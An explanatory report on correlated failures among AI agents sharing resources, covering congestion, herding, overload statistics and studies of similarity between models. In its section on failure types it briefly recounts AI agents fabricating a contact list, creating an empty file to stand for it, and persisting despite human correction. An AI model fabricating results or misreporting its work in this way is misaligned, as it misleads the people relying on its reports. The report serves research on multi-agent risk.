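# Correlated failure among AI agents that share one environment: congestion, herding and the role of diversity

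## What correlated failure among agents is

Correlated failure among AI agents happens when many agents make the same harmful choice or error together, so their mistakes add up instead of cancelling out. For example, a computing service might have two identical servers, A and B, that can each process 600 jobs a minute, and 1,000 software assistants that each send one job a minute. A status page lists A as lightly loaded and B as busy. Every assistant reads the page and sends its job to A, which receives 400 more jobs than it can process while B stands idle, even though the two servers together could handle 1,200. The page was accurate when the assistants read it, and any one of them acting alone would have done well to pick A.

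An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions on its own. The agents discussed here mostly run on large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, add that an agent adapts its decisions instead of following a set plan, which lets it handle more variety but often makes it less reliable. The agents' shared environment is the set of resources that several agents act on at once, such as roads, markets or the two servers. A congestible resource, such as a server, serves each user worse as more use it. A shared signal is information that many agents receive at the same time. The status page is one, and a price or a traffic tip can be too. Overload is demand above capacity in a given round.

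In game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own. A thousand assistants on server A is not an equilibrium, because any one of them would get its job done sooner by moving to B. Five hundred on each server is an equilibrium, but a vast number of different arrangements produce that split, and nothing in the situation indicates which server a given assistant should choose. Assistants that apply the same fixed rule to the same page cannot divide at all, because the rule gives them all the same answer.

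One solution is a mixed strategy, a rule that picks among the options at random with fixed probabilities. If each assistant flips its own fair coin, A receives 500 jobs on average, and in about 19 minutes out of 20 the number falls between 469 and 531, well below capacity. This is also an equilibrium, because both servers then have the same expected wait and no assistant gains by favouring one. The coins must be separate, since a single coin for the whole population would send all 1,000 jobs to one server.

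### The El Farol bar problem

The best-known version of this puzzle comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, used to have Irish music on Thursday nights. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *The El Farol Bar Problem*, people went if they expected few others to be there and stayed at home if they expected a crowd. Arthur's *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994) turned this into a thought experiment. Each week 100 people decide independently whether to go, and the evening is pleasant only if 60 or fewer turn up.

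Suppose all of them use the same forecasting method. If it predicts 40 guests, all 100 people go, and if it predicts 80, nobody goes, so the forecast is wrong either way. More data or a better method would not help, because the forecast fails because everyone uses it. Arthur concluded that the problem has "no deductively rational solution".

People can carry several rough rules in their heads (the same as last week, say, or the average of the last four weeks) and act on whichever has predicted best lately. Arthur reasoned that if 70 percent of the rules in use forecast more than 60 guests for a while, only about 30 people come. The rules that forecast about 30 then look accurate and those that forecast more than 60 look wrong, so people change rules and the balance returns. The mix balances when about 40 percent of the rules forecast more than 60 guests, because about 60 people then come.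 In the working-paper version, *Inductive Reasoning, Bounded Rationality and the Bar Problem* (1994), he reports that individual beliefs never settle down, although the population of beliefs converges to a stable pattern.

All of this depends on people using different rules. If 100 copies of one program took their place, with the same rules and the same record of past weeks, then each Thursday either all of them would go or none would.

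Randomising also helps at the bar, though less than it does with the servers. If each person goes with a probability of 0.6, attendance averages 60 but still exceeds 60 on a little under half of all nights, because the bar has no spare room to absorb chance variation. The excess is usually small, though. More than 70 people come on only one or two nights in a hundred, whereas all 100 come if they share a forecast that is too low.

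Kets's *The Costs of Miscoordination* treats the bar game as one example of a much more general class of problems, and later literature supports this view. In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang generalised the game into the Minority Game, in which players choose between two sides and the smaller side wins. Researchers have since had language models play versions of the bar game.

### Four ways of failing together

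Agents can fail together for quite different reasons, and a repair that suits one may do nothing for another.

The agents pile up on server A because they respond in the same way to the same signal. They don't need to communicate or even know about each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "correlated decision-making at scale" and defines it as many agents independently reaching the same decision at the same time because they act on common signals.

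Copying happens when an agent sees what others have chosen or concluded and goes along with it. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues imagine a panel of AI strategists planning a product launch. One agent argues early for an aggressive social-media campaign, the rest agree, and trade shows and business partnerships drop out of the plan. Each agent that agrees gives the remaining ones more reason to agree. The term "herding" covers both copying and the convergence of agents that merely react alike.

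An error can also spread from one agent to others that take it as input. The AI Village, a public experiment, gives models from several companies a group chat and shared files. In mid-2025 four of its agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a matching name, and the agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. Reid and colleagues report that they searched for four days while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. Using a mix of models did not stop the error from spreading. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a slower version of the same process. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, and after each round the researchers tested whether it could still answer factual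 questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite.

Finally, agents may depend on a common supplier. If a model provider's servers go down, every agent that relies on them stops, even if the agents would have made different choices. A flaw can also spread through a shared supplier. In one scenario in the 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, an attacker tampers with a popular online tool and, within hours, reaches agents at dozens of organisations that have no dealings with each other.

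Most of these cases can be told apart by considering what would happen if the agents could not send each other messages. Copying and the spread of errors would stop, while the rush to server A and an outage at the supplier would continue unchanged. The outage, unlike the rush, would also hit agents that had all chosen differently. This report is about agents that respond alike to one signal and agents that copy each other. The categories overlap somewhat, since a hidden flaw in a widely used model is a supplier's fault and also a reason the agents running on it respond alike.

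### When agreement helps

Agents sometimes need to behave alike. It matters little whether drivers keep left or right, as long as they all do the same. Hammond and colleagues tested a similar convention in simulations where one model described road scenes and two versions of GPT-3.5 chose what to do when an emergency vehicle approached. The researchers had trained one version on the American practice of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. This pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models with neither training failed in 2 of 40. Forty simulations with an old model provide little evidence about how often real vehicles would collide, but the wide gap shows that the difference between the agents caused the failure in this experiment.

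Whether agents should make the same choice depends on how the value of an option changes as more of them take it. A side of the road or a file format becomes more useful with each additional user, whereas a particular route home becomes slower once it is busy. A developer therefore cannot cure congestion by making models less alike in every respect, because driving assistants that should choose different routes must still drive on the same side of the road.

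An organisation that has five agents review a document wants them to agree when they are right but not to share mistakes. If they all make the same mistakes, the fifth review adds almost nothing to the first.

### Where the concern about AI agents comes from

Three reports from 2025 and 2026 raise the concern that agents running on shared models will fail together. They differ on what the danger is, and there is less evidence behind them than the number of reports might suggest.

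The broadest account is "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI", a catalogue of risks from many interacting AI systems by Hammond and colleagues, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025. It argues that there are few leading models because only well-funded developers can train them, and that if this continues, many agents will run on a small number of similar models and share failure modes, security holes and biases. Overlapping training data could make the agents even more alike, as could training new models on the output of older ones. The report infers this from the economics of the industry and does not measure how similarly the resulting agents behave. The passage closest to the server example is a footnote to its account of the 2010 "flash crash", when US share prices plunged and trading algorithms contributed to the turbulence. According to the footnote, instability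 can arise if agents with similar strategies all buy or sell at once on the same signal, and the problem might grow much worse if a handful of models made the decisions for a vast number of seemingly diverse agents.

Reid and colleagues, writing for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, in July 2025, looked at a narrower setting in which one organisation controls all the agents. They named "monoculture collapse" as one of six ways such a system can fail. Agents that run on the same or similar models have the same blind spots, so adding agents does not add safety. In their example, a bank detects fraud with five specialised agents, all variants of one base model. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the base model misreads, so all five agents pass the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Reid and colleagues distinguish this from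 conformity bias, their term for agents swaying each other in discussion, because monoculture is present before the agents exchange anything.

The fraud case is invented. Gradient Institute's later explainer, *Scaling Sameness*, acknowledges that monoculture collapse was "largely a theoretical concern" in mid-2025 and points to evidence that has appeared since. The main evidence is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), which compared more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. The similarity was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, and it held across different developers.

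That is good evidence for the fraud case, where the harm comes from agents sharing a wrong answer. It is less direct evidence for the server case, because no benchmark could have marked sending a job to A as wrong. Agents might also answer test questions alike and still spread out over two servers, or answer differently and still crowd onto one. How much agents' choices move together in a crowded environment has to be measured separately.

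The August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, comes closest to treating congestion as a problem of its own. The report separates two ideas that earlier reports tend to conflate. "Model monoculture" is the sharing of a base model, training history or prompt, and its main result is false agreement. Correlated decision-making needs only a common signal, though monoculture amplifies it. The report's concern is that this leads to what it calls destabilising dynamics. In its example, many consumers let agents choose their insurer or energy retailer. One seller cuts its price slightly, and a large part of the market switches to it at once. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, and the agents all switch to the next-cheapest firm, which does the same.

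The switching market is also hypothetical, but its failure could occur without any connection between agents, as long as many separate assistants read the same prices. This matters because, according to the paper's consultations with industry, organisations rarely connect their agents to each other on purpose.

The report's evidence on shared environments comes from the flash crash, which did not involve language models, and from GovSim, a set of simulations in which groups of language-model agents draw on a common fishery, pasture or tolerance for pollution. Hammond and colleagues also cite GovSim, in which even the most advanced of the 15 models tested sustained the resource in only 54 percent of runs. The simulations do show agents ruining something they share, but for a different reason. An agent in the fishery gains in the short run by taking more fish, whereas an assistant stuck on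 server A would be better off leaving.

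## How correlated choices raise the chance of overload

The thousand assistants that all chose server A are an extreme case. Agents that share a model or a signal usually agree only some of the time, but in a large population even a weak tendency to agree can overload a resource. Suppose 100 agents use a service that can handle 60 requests a round. Each agent sends a request in half of all rounds, so demand averages 50 requests whether or not their choices are correlated. If the agents decide independently, demand exceeds capacity in about 1.8 percent of rounds. If the pairwise correlation between their choices is 0.2, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, demand can exceed capacity in about 35 percent of rounds.

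### The variance of total demand

The two populations differ in how much demand varies around its mean. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures this spread, as does its square root, the standard deviation.

An agent's choice counts as 1 if the agent sends a request and 0 if it does not, and p is the probability that it sends one. The variance of that choice is p(1 − p). It is largest when p is 0.5, where the agent is hardest to predict, and zero when the agent always or never sends a request.

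Total demand is the sum of N such choices. To find its variance, add up the agents' deviations from their averages and square the sum. Multiplying out gives N terms in which an agent's deviation multiplies itself, and each of these averages p(1 − p). It also gives N(N − 1) terms in which the deviations of two different agents multiply each other, and each of these averages ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the pairwise correlation. Together they come to:

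variance of total demand = N p (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, use this formula to explain why language-model agents that reason alike might overload a resource more often than agents that choose at random. The first part, N p (1 − p), is the variance that independent agents would produce. The second part multiplies it, and it grows with N − 1 because each agent can coincide with every other one. (Research on the Minority Game tracks the same variance under the name of volatility.)

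For 100 independent agents with p = 0.5, average demand is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, so a capacity of 60 lies two standard deviations above the average. With ρ = 0.2, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, rising from 25 to 520. The standard deviation rises to about 23, so the same spare capacity of 10 covers less than half a standard deviation.

Much smaller correlations matter too, because 100 agents form 9,900 ordered pairs and each correlated pair adds to the variance. A correlation of 0.01 nearly doubles the variance and raises the overload rate to about 7 percent. Someone who watched only two agents would need around 40,000 rounds to tell that correlation from zero.

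Correlation can also be slightly negative. Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019), in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, show that the lowest correlation 100 such choices can all share is −1/99 when the average total is a whole number. At that correlation, the multiplier is zero and total demand never varies. A dispatcher that picked exactly 50 agents at random each round would achieve this. Independent agents do slightly worse, but they need no dispatcher.

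### Why identical agents can be harmless

The figure of 35 percent comes from a beta-binomial distribution and depends on the shape of that distribution as well as its variance. Each round starts with a random draw of one probability that applies to all 100 agents. Each agent then sends a request with that probability, independently of the others. The shared probability represents the influence of a common signal, such as a status page that makes every agent more likely to send a request when the service looks quiet. In the example, this probability follows a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2, which forms a smooth hump between 0 and 1, centred on 0.5.

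Once the shared probability is fixed, the agents choose independently, so their choices are correlated only because that probability varies. The correlation ρ equals the variance of the shared probability divided by p(1 − p), which here is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2.

The rule also explains why separate coin flips worked for the assistants with two servers. If 100 copies of one program each use their own random numbers to send a request half the time, their shared probability of sending stays fixed, so ρ is zero and the overload rate stays at 1.8 percent. If the copies instead send a request only when the status page shows a quiet service, that probability switches between 0 and 1, and ρ is 1. Mori and Johnson likewise blame similar deterministic reasoning about the same recent history, and consider a shared random policy safe as long as the agents randomise independently.

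Adding a little randomness to a strong common response does little to prevent overload. If the page shows the service as quiet half the time and busy half the time, and each copy sends a request with probability 0.9 when it looks quiet and 0.1 when it looks busy, the choices of any two copies still have a correlation of 0.64. The copies then overload the service in almost half of all rounds.

### Why tests of averages miss the problem

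With ρ = 0.2, the beta-binomial puts demand above 60 in about 35 percent of rounds and below 40 in another 35 percent, and these cancel out in the average. Independent agents keep demand between 40 and 60 in about 96 percent of rounds. In a typical overload, demand exceeds capacity by about 2 requests when agents are independent and by about 15 when they are correlated. To bring the correlated overload rate back below 1.8 percent, the operator would need a capacity of 93, nearly enough to serve every agent at once.

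Testing a single agent cannot reveal any of this, because each agent sends a request half the time in both populations. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* that models which perform well alone can still destabilise a system together, in ways that no evaluation of individual models can detect.

An operator who cannot see individual choices can still estimate their average correlation from the variance of the total. Saurabh Kohli's *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) describes how. In the example, an operator who knows that each agent sends a request half the time would expect a variance of 25 if the agents were independent. An observed variance of 520 is 20.8 times as large, which implies ρ = 0.2. This method is far more sensitive than comparing pairs of agents. If successive rounds are independent, 100 rounds of totals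 are enough to notice the doubling in variance that a correlation of 0.01 causes. However, the method does not identify the cause. The total will swing in the same way whether the agents all have more work in the afternoon or all misread the same signal.

The effect of correlation on overload depends on spare capacity. Mori and Johnson reason that a wider spread of demand puts more probability above capacity, and they apply this to agents whose average demand exactly equals capacity. In that case, with 100 agents and a capacity of 50, correlation raises the overload rate only from 46 to 49 percent, although the overloads become larger. With a capacity of 40, it lowers the rate from 97 to 64 percent, because correlated agents also produce more quiet rounds. Correlation therefore raises the overload rate most when capacity is far enough above average demand that independent users would rarely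 exceed it.

### The effective number of independent agents

Another way to express the same variance is to ask how many independent agents would produce it. The average choice of M independent agents has a variance of p(1 − p)/M. For N correlated agents, the average choice has a variance of p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

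The 100 agents in the example have an effective number of 100/20.8, or 4.8, so their average choice varies about as much as the average choice of five independent agents. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) traces the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who used it in 1965 for survey samples in which people from the same cluster tend to give similar answers.

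Adding agents hardly changes the result. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.2 have an effective number of 3.6, and a thousand have 4.98. As N grows, the 1 in the denominator becomes negligible next to (N − 1)ρ, so the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is 5 here.

Suppose the service grows tenfold, to 1,000 agents and a capacity of 600. Independent agents would then overload it in less than one round in a billion, because their random differences cancel out more completely in a larger group. Correlated agents would still overload it in 35 percent of rounds, so the operator would get almost none of the usual benefit of pooling many users.

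The ceiling holds only if the correlation ρ stays constant as the population grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna show that the effective number can keep rising if ρ shrinks as agents are added, and that it rises in proportion to N if ρ falls at least as fast as 1/N. Adding copies of the same agent would not normally lower ρ.

Guneet Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured correlated errors in a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven families decided how pairs of sentences relate logically, and the paper compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent votes. The first five judges provided nearly all of that, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6.

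### The error that does not average out

The same result applies to quantities that agents estimate, such as a waiting time or a price. If each agent's error has variance σ² and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Ross and colleagues separate the two terms this way and then test the idea in simulated markets. The first term comes from the agents' independent mistakes and shrinks as N grows. The second comes from mistakes they share and does not depend on N. In the 100-agent example, with σ² equal to p(1 − p), or 0.25, the first term is 0.002 and the second is 0.05. Adding more agents would therefore remove at most about 4 percent of the variance.

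The decision theorists Clemen and Winkler (1985) described this limit in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, which studied how much a decision-maker learns from sources whose errors are related. They found that many dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on their combined precision "tend to be remarkably low".

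The effect of correlation is easy to miscalculate. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes using consensus among several AI agents to reduce failures to 3.4 per million. It models correlation by assuming that all the agents share one outcome with probability ρ and otherwise act independently. The failure rate is then ρ times the error rate of one agent, plus (1 − ρ) times the failure rate of an independent group. The paper concludes that 11 agents with an error rate of 5 percent could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This contradicts its own formula, which gives a failure rate of nearly 5 percent at that correlation, about the same as a single agent's. Even a correlation of 0.01 gives at least 500 failures per million, more than 100 times the target.

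### What a single correlation figure leaves out

The 35 percent figure comes from the beta-binomial distribution, and other patterns with the same correlation give very different overload rates. In every row below, 100 agents each send a request half the time, so average demand is 50 requests.

| How the agents choose | Correlation | Demand above 60 | Demand above 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 1.8% | almost never |
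| Shared probability from the beta distribution | 0.2 | 35% | 3% |
| Shared probability of either 0.28 or 0.72 | 0.2 | 50% | almost never |
| All alike in a fifth of rounds, otherwise independently | 0.2 | 11% | 10% |
| Five independent groups of 20 identical agents | 0.19 on average | 19% | 3% |

The agents that act alike in a fifth of rounds overload the service less than a third as often as the beta-binomial agents, but in most of their overloads all 100 arrive at once. A server that slows down gradually might handle these rarer, larger overloads better than frequent mild ones, but a power grid that fails completely above some level would not.

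Fontana and colleagues studied a similar problem in banking, where each of 100 borrowers either defaults or does not. With a default probability of 26.6 percent and a correlation of one sixth, they found that the 90th percentile of the number of defaults can be anywhere from 21 to 82. The beta-binomial gives 53. The same approach, applied to the 100 agents with a correlation of 0.2, gives an overload rate between 0.5 and 81 percent. The lowest rate requires a contrived pattern in which exactly 60 agents arrive in most rounds and none in most of the others, but it shows that correlated agents can in principle overload a resource less often than independent ones. *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables* (2020) describes the assumptions behind the beta-binomial as "critical, yet non-verifiable", so the 35 percent overload rate is best read as an illustration of what a correlation of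 0.2 can do.

Correlation coefficients do not fully capture tail dependence, the tendency of extreme outcomes to occur together. When each agent either sends a request or does not, the extreme outcome is nearly all of them sending at once, and pairwise correlations do not determine how often that happens. For example, three agents might share a resource with room for two, with each sending a request half the time and every pair having a correlation of zero. If all three are independent, they all send requests in one round in eight. But if either one or all three send requests in each round, with the four possible combinations equally likely, every pair is still independent, yet all three send requests in one round in four.

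Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a whole group fails together. In a test on 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 5.2 percent of them, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted 2.3 percent. The observed rate rests on only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and wrong answers are not the same as requests to a server. Still, the result raises the concern that estimates based on pairwise figures could understate the risk of a simultaneous rush.

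The correlation also doesn't measure the average number of requests. If every agent sends a request in every round, they overload the service every time, but ρ is undefined because their choices never vary. Mori and Johnson set such undefined correlations to zero when they calculate a group's diversity, so this group would count as fully diverse.

Finally, correlation can rise when it does the most damage. Saurabh Kohli examined 20 large American stocks between 1990 and 2022 and found an average pairwise correlation of 0.18 in calm markets and 0.48 on the most turbulent tenth of days. By the formula above, the 20 stocks behaved like about 4.5 independent ones in calm periods and about 2 under stress. AI agents may not follow the same pattern, but an alarming signal that reaches all of them could plausibly have a similar effect. If the correlation in the 100-agent beta-binomial rose from 0.2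 to 0.5, the overload rate would increase only from 35 to 43 percent, but the share of rounds with more than 90 requests would rise from 3 to 20 percent. An operator who estimated the correlation mostly from calm rounds would underestimate the risk of these extreme rounds.

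## Why similar agents choose alike

The overload formulas take the correlation ρ as given and don't explain what causes it. An agent's choices depend on its program and on what the program reads, and many agents can share either. They may run on the same model, or on different models with overlapping training data or similar tuning. They may also have the same written instructions or follow the same live information. Researchers have measured the effects of sharing a model or a description of the situation, but how much overlapping training data and similar tuning contribute is still mostly conjecture.

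### The same weights

Every copy of a model has the same weights, which are the numbers set during training. Copies given the same prompt therefore compute the same probability for each possible answer. The software then draws each copy's answer at random according to those probabilities, so two copies can answer differently, but they rarely will if one answer has most of the probability.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how often copies of the same model agree. They gave 16 models 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. One version of each question asked only for a valid answer. Another offered a reward only for matching another language model's answer, and a third only for giving a different one. Each model answered every version 50 times, with no memory of its earlier answers, and 301 people answered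 the same questions for small cash bonuses. The agreement rate is the chance that two answers drawn at random are the same.

| Who answered | No reward for either | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies of the same model agreed about four times as often as people did when neither agreeing nor differing was rewarded. Rewards changed their behavior in the intended direction, but when rewarded for differing, copies still gave the same answer almost seven times as often as people did. All 16 models were worse than people at differing, though the margin varied widely. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for Gemma 3 27B, which averaged fewer than two distinct answers per question in 50 attempts.

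The models' written reasoning suggests that they understood the task. When the task rewarded different answers, they mostly wrote about choosing something obscure, but copies that look for an obscure answer in the same way can easily choose the same one. Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy of itself lowered agreement by only two percentage points.

The reward may not explain all of the fall from 58 to 27 percent, because the prompts that offered it also told the models to think thoroughly. When the researchers added that instruction to the neutral prompt for 14 of the models, agreement between copies fell from 57 to 45 percent even without a reward.

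Ballestero and colleagues also tried to make the answers more varied by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness is used in choosing an answer. At the highest temperature each model allowed, its copies agreed less in all three versions, so they got better at differing and worse at matching. At the lowest temperature they agreed more. People were still better at differing than the models were at their highest setting.

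Listing the options first helped more. The researchers asked 14 models to write down up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Copies agreed 12 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the same models when they were simply trying to differ. The models had no trouble producing long lists, so a shortage of known answers cannot explain their poor results. They were still not choosing evenly, since perfectly random picks from such lists would match only about 2 percent of the time. (A private random number from outside the model would avoid this weakness.)

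Pairing different models reduced agreement in every version. In the version that rewarded differing, agreement fell to 8 percent, still twice the human rate. Pairs of models that agreed often without any reward also tended to agree often when differing was rewarded. Giving each model a persona with the age, occupation and other traits of a human participant made copies of the same model behave more like humans, but did not help different models to differ.

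### Games that copies play well and badly

The models in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones do better. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by having two copies of each play one-round games against each other. Each copy saw a table of payoffs and knew that the other player ran on the same model, but the two could not communicate. The researchers rotated the labels of the actions so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like coordination. They scored each result against the lowest-paying Nash equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy. A score of 0 matches that equilibrium, +1 is the best possible joint outcome and −1 is the worst.

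Copies of the same model generally did well when the best outcome required them to act alike. In the stag hunt, where two players gain most by cooperating but each has a safer option alone, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B scored between 0.7 and 0.9. They did equally well in a public-goods game, where both players benefit from each other's contributions. Most models also scored above zero in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other.

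The models did worst in anti-coordination games, where the players gain by choosing different actions. Several models with downloadable weights, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5. In the simplest such game, each player chooses between two actions and gets 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. At equilibrium each player flips a fair coin, so their choices differ half the time. A score of −0.5 means their choices differ only a quarter of the time, which is worse than chance.

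The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored well above zero in these games. This is surprising because copies that follow the same rule on the same information cannot do so in the simple case. If each picks the first action with probability q, they differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most one half. They can beat a coin flip only if something distinguishes them. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player number to break the tie, but they also describe querying them as Players 1 and 2. Those labels would be enough, since Player 1 could take the first action and Player 2 the second.

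Larger groups did worse. Sinishaw and colleagues tested 11 of the models, excluding the two commercial ones, in games between two teams of two or three agents. One was a congestion game in which both teams lose as the load on a resource grows. With two actions, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B scored about 0.5, but most of the others scored below zero. With three actions, even these two scored slightly below zero. The researchers ran each team game only eight or nine times, so small differences between models mean little. Still, the results give no reason to expect that success between two copies will carry over to larger groups.

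### Overlapping training data

Models from different developers also resemble each other, and a common explanation is that they learned from much of the same text. Commercial developers keep most details of their training private, so researchers who measure the resemblance can usually only suggest its cause.

Many measures of how similar models are start from wrong answers, because good models agree on most right ones anyway. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two of the 71 models on the Helm leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time. On HuggingFace's leaderboard of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for guessing.

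Having the same developer raised agreement by 2 percentage points on Helm and by 7 on HuggingFace. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. The increase on HuggingFace was about 5 points. Some pairs were so similar that a hidden connection seems likely. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

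Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κₚ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time agree on 82 percent of answers. If they instead agree on 91 percent, κₚ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

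Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity, measured by κₚ, rose strongly with accuracy on both tests they used. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

Later studies confirm that models from different developers share errors, and most suggest that the developer makes only a modest difference. Among 15 recent models, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Guneet Kohli's mixed panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators by the same calculation.

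Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may not prevent many shared errors. If two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both accept the same false claim is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each err 20 percent of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors, ρ, from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate of shared errors from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. But if the second model comes from another family and errs 25 percent of the time, the rate is 9.5 percent even at the lower correlation. Gorbett and colleagues found a difference in correlation of about this size between same-family and cross-family pairs, using a method that reads a model's judgement from its internal activity. The rate of shared errors was 9.8 percent within families and only fell to 8.9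 percent across them. With a second way of reading the models, it was slightly higher across families.

Two models may also fail together because a question is hard or one wrong option is especially tempting. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, estimated both effects from other models' answers and then looked for any remaining similarity. Among 18 models from six families, they found more joint failures than difficulty could explain, and more shared wrong answers than tempting options could explain. They name three possible causes: shared training data, distillation (training one model on another's output) and similar tuning. Their test can detect dependence between models but cannot identify which of these causes produced it.

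### Tuning towards preferred answers

After a model's initial training, developers tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. If they all reward the same kind of answer, tuning could push different models towards it. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models were more similar to each other, and that this trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. This fits the idea, though they call the analysis preliminary.

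Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, suggest how tuning could make models' answers more alike. They had 25 people rate each of a set of answers to open-ended requests and compared the ratings with those of reward models, the programs that score answers during tuning. The reward models matched human ratings less well when people's tastes differed, even if the answers were of similar overall quality. A reward model that overlooks such differences could favour one standard answer, but the study did not follow any model through tuning to test this.

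Jiang and colleagues also measured how similar the answers are. They gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, collected 50 answers per request from each model and turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two answers with the same meaning have a similarity of about 1. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The researchers suggest shared data or training on AI-generated text as possible causes.

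These figures are hard to interpret because any two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found that 20 to 32 percent of answer pairs expressing clearly different ideas also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Without a comparable set of human answers, nobody can say whether it is unusual.

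Counting the ideas in models' answers shows more clearly how models might crowd onto one option. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, about 80 percent of the 750 answers compared it to a river. The rest used dozens of other comparisons, so the models could produce alternatives but seldom did. Answers about time were among the least varied in the study, which covered 12 topics.

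### The same prompt and software

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, describes the situation and carries out its choices. Many agents may use the same harness even if their owners don't know each other. *Agent Behavior Maps* (Fujikawa, Tamura et al., 2026) compared combinations of models and harnesses by the probabilities they gave to different actions in the same situations. Changing part of the harness shifted an agent's behaviour, and the combined effect of several changes was roughly the sum of their separate effects, though this approximation was less accurate in some environments than in others.

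A harness can determine whether a population synchronises. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 agents at points on a circle. At each of 100 steps, every agent read the others' positions relative to its own and chose to advance, stay or move back. The instructions did not tell the agents to synchronise.

The software described the others' positions either as six summary numbers or as a histogram showing the share of agents in each of 24 sections of the circle, with the sections labelled by their centres or by their boundaries. Ezaki and colleagues measured alignment on a scale from 0 (agents spread evenly) to 1 (all agents at the same point). They counted a population as aligned if it finished at 0.9 or above, and repeated each test from six starting arrangements.

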